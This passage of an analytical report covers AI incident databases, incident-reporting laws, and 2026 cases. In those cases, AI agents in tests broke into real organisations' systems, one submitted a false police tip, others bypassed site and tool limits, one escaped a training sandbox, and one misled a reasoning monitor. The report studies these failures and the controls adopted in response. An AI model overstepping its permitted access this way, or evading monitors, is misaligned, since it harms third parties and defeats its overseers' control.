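In the robotaxi cases in this report, the AIID entries came too late to have prompted Waymo's changes. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, two months before the AIID entry was created. Atherton created the closed-lane entry on 19 June, a month after Waymo had left the freeways and three days after it began installing new software. The school bus entry relies on articles from 4 December 2025 onwards, by which time Waymo had updated the whole fleet. NHTSA had opened its school bus investigation in October after seeing a media report.

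Companies may still use the entries privately, but outsiders cannot measure the effect. An engineer who reads about a rival's failure and adds a test for it has no reason to announce the change. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 news articles from three incident datasets to classify how organisations respond to AI failures, and acknowledges that this method cannot capture undisclosed repairs.

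The databases have influenced research and public debate. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, classified 202 AIAAIC incidents by cause, responsible party and how they came to light. Our World in Data (2026) republishes the AIID's annual counts. In *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), the AIID's founder lists educators, central banks and consultants among its users and reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025.

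The databases influence rules less directly. McGregor says he and his colleagues helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, which led two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, to start work on incident standards. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and prepare the way for federal reporting. McGregor discusses the bill but does not claim the AIID inspired it.

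McGregor also admits that his larger plan has failed so far. He expected companies and governments to contribute their own incident records, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he hoped. He attributes this to liability, since engineers need a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone to prevent the next case, but the victim's lawyer will demand that account in court. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That could make products safer, but outsiders would still have to rely on press reports.

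### Legal duties to report

A law can require companies to report facts they would not volunteer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and noted that nobody had yet introduced AI incident reporting on a wide scale. The two most important attempts to do so are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

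| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful general-purpose models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | The model's developer |
| To whom | National market regulator | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Possible orders | Withdrawal, recall or ban | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None from that office |
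| December 2026 | Main duties postponed | In force | In force |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten days to report a death, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, describes even these deadlines as slow. All three are much shorter than the 59 days it took for the flooded Waymo car to appear in the AIID.

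Article 73's reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems has had little practical effect so far. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so most providers probably have nothing to report until then. The Act also leaves cars almost entirely to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so a flooded robotaxi in Europe would not fall under Article 73 even after 2028.

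The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It covers models that pose a "systemic risk" under the Act, roughly the largest ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines, and it can require a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. This power is the closest equivalent in AI law to the California DMV's power over robotaxi permits.

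SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not let the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general take a model out of service because of what an incident report contains. The office collects the reports, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to file one. If a report describes a dangerous model, the office can do little more than pass the information on.

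The public will also learn less from these reports than from a vehicle recall. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised annual summary is not due until January 2027. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But incident databases were built so that developers could check their own models for faults found in a rival's, and developers cannot do that without details.

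Both laws also cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, McGregor notes, and no infrastructure yet exists to collect, analyse and share incident data on a large scale. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into a stranger's computer system during a test and nobody was hurt, the break-in would not meet that condition, although it might qualify on another ground if the agent had deceived its developer to escape monitoring.

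## Internet access for AI agents after the incidents of 2026

Break-ins of this kind happened in 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the Claude and GPT models. They occurred during tests and training rather than in publicly released products, though Anthropic later reported milder incidents from its internal use. In response, both companies restricted their AI agents' access to live networks. These agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

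### Four break-ins in old transcripts

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

All three incidents came from security exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. The model's task was to retrieve a secret from a target computer in a fictional scenario. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public products, because these tests measure what a model can do without them.

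Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Detection therefore depended on Anthropic's own records, and its first search missed a set of runs. Anthropic found these in August 2026 while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

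The four incidents involved seven runs, a tiny share of the total, but that share means little without knowing how many runs had a model online. A separate test gives a better idea of the risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave internet access to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time, but no longer is.

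### Anthropic's changing account of the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It concluded that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise, because their written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blamed the open internet connection and two faults in the models: they reasoned with bias, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and they pursued a task recklessly.

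The best evidence for the new account comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would therefore have helped far more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5, but blocking internet access would have stopped both models.

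Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated security exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The arithmetic is the same as for Waymo's flooded roads. Suppose configuration errors leave 10 of every 10,000 test runs online, and the models take severely harmful actions in those runs as often as they did in the exercise. Mythos 5 would do so in about eight runs and the newer models in about three. If better checks cut the number of runs left online from ten to one, the newer models would average about 0.3 such runs per 10,000.

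Monitoring is a further safeguard, but not every kind would have worked. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning misled the monitor, too, into treating everything as simulated.

### No internet by default

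After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused security tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Before restarting the internal tests, it installed a live monitor that can end a run and alert a person, searched recent transcripts for escapes, and moved the riskiest tests into more strongly isolated systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the security tests and most of the training.

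Outside testers had to commit to new practices before they could resume:

- Security tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester checks that the exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way outside it.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area.

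Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. A model that finds a working connection after being told that none exists has some reason to treat the connection as fake. An instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

Anthropic admitted that a company-wide security effort earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most of them, it had only run an automated review of a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. This largely explains why a January break-in went undiscovered until August.

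### From security tests to all evaluations

The August default covered security tests. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious incidents from a wider range of work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that a site had restricted, and bypassed limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

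Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This broad limit makes sense because ordinary tasks had also led Claude to act on real sites without permission. There is no sign that Anthropic also cut off its employees' everyday use of Claude, the other setting in its report.

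The incident with the clearest public date happened on 18 July, before the August measures existed, so these incidents do not show that the measures failed.

### The Philadelphia police tip

A Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), though it had none. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives.

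Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. By then 81 days had passed. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were furious and complained that nobody had informed them for months. Police officials later met representatives of the company.

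Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reported that the company took more than two months to discover it. If so, at most 19 days passed between the discovery and the call to the police. Discovering the tip late is a less serious failing than withholding the news for months, but the police still could do nothing about a lead they did not know was false. A convincing tip that got past the filter could have sent detectives after the wrong person for weeks.

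In its report, Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left out the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are fair reasons for not publishing the names, but neither explains why it took so long to find out that Claude had sent the tip.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks when it announced new security rules on 18 August. The pause followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the rules, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training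 run on hold over cyber risks* adds that many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published harmful software that was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the rules, one of its agents reached the live internet during training. The agent was practising web searches and should have seen only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

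The press gave different reasons for the pause. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects it with agents' behaviour on government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links it to the separate escape of 20 September, as does OpenAI's own statement. TechSpot also reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

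Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to verify that it had closed the gap and to attack its own restrictions again to look for others. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, work resumed in offline environments on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with the restriction on internet access still in place.

Radar Digital also reports that OpenAI strengthened its controls against unauthorised access. If OpenAI's kill switch did fail in September, the company needed to repair the switch too, because the August rules achieve little if staff cannot stop a run they have decided to pause.

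### Who decides on reconnection

| | Anthropic, security tests | Anthropic, other evaluations | OpenAI, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Anthropic, about seven months late in one case | Anthropic, over two months late in one case | OpenAI |
| Who set the limit | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What changed | No internet by default from August | No live internet from October | No live internet from October |
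| Access restored since | By exception only | None known | None known |

No regulator imposed these limits, unlike the California DMV's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. Anthropic's August rules suggest what reconnection might require. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted area. That condition is reasonable, although Anthropic helps judge whether a test meets it.

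METR provides some outside scrutiny. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended. But METR's task is to investigate the four break-ins, and there is no sign that Anthropic needs METR's approval to reconnect a model to the internet.

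Outside observers doubted that the companies' measures went far enough. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were delaying some releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping". In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, expected more such incidents and said the task was increasingly to govern what authority agents have and which actions need approval. When Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, it said it tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. This is a good reason to test dangerous abilities early, but it doesn't justify testing them on a network that nobody has checked.

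Keeping agents offline also gives the companies little evidence of how they would behave online, just as keeping robotaxis off the freeway gives little evidence of how they would drive there. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do online. Training on stored copies of the web could even make the problem worse if models learn that what looks like the internet is usually a copy.

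The companies could restore access in stages, as robotaxi developers do when they return cars to the road with safety drivers. For example, an agent might at first be allowed to read only a few live sites, and a person would review anything before the agent submitted it. The companies would then have to count both the submissions the reviewer refused, which are like a safety driver's interventions, and the harmful ones the reviewer let through.
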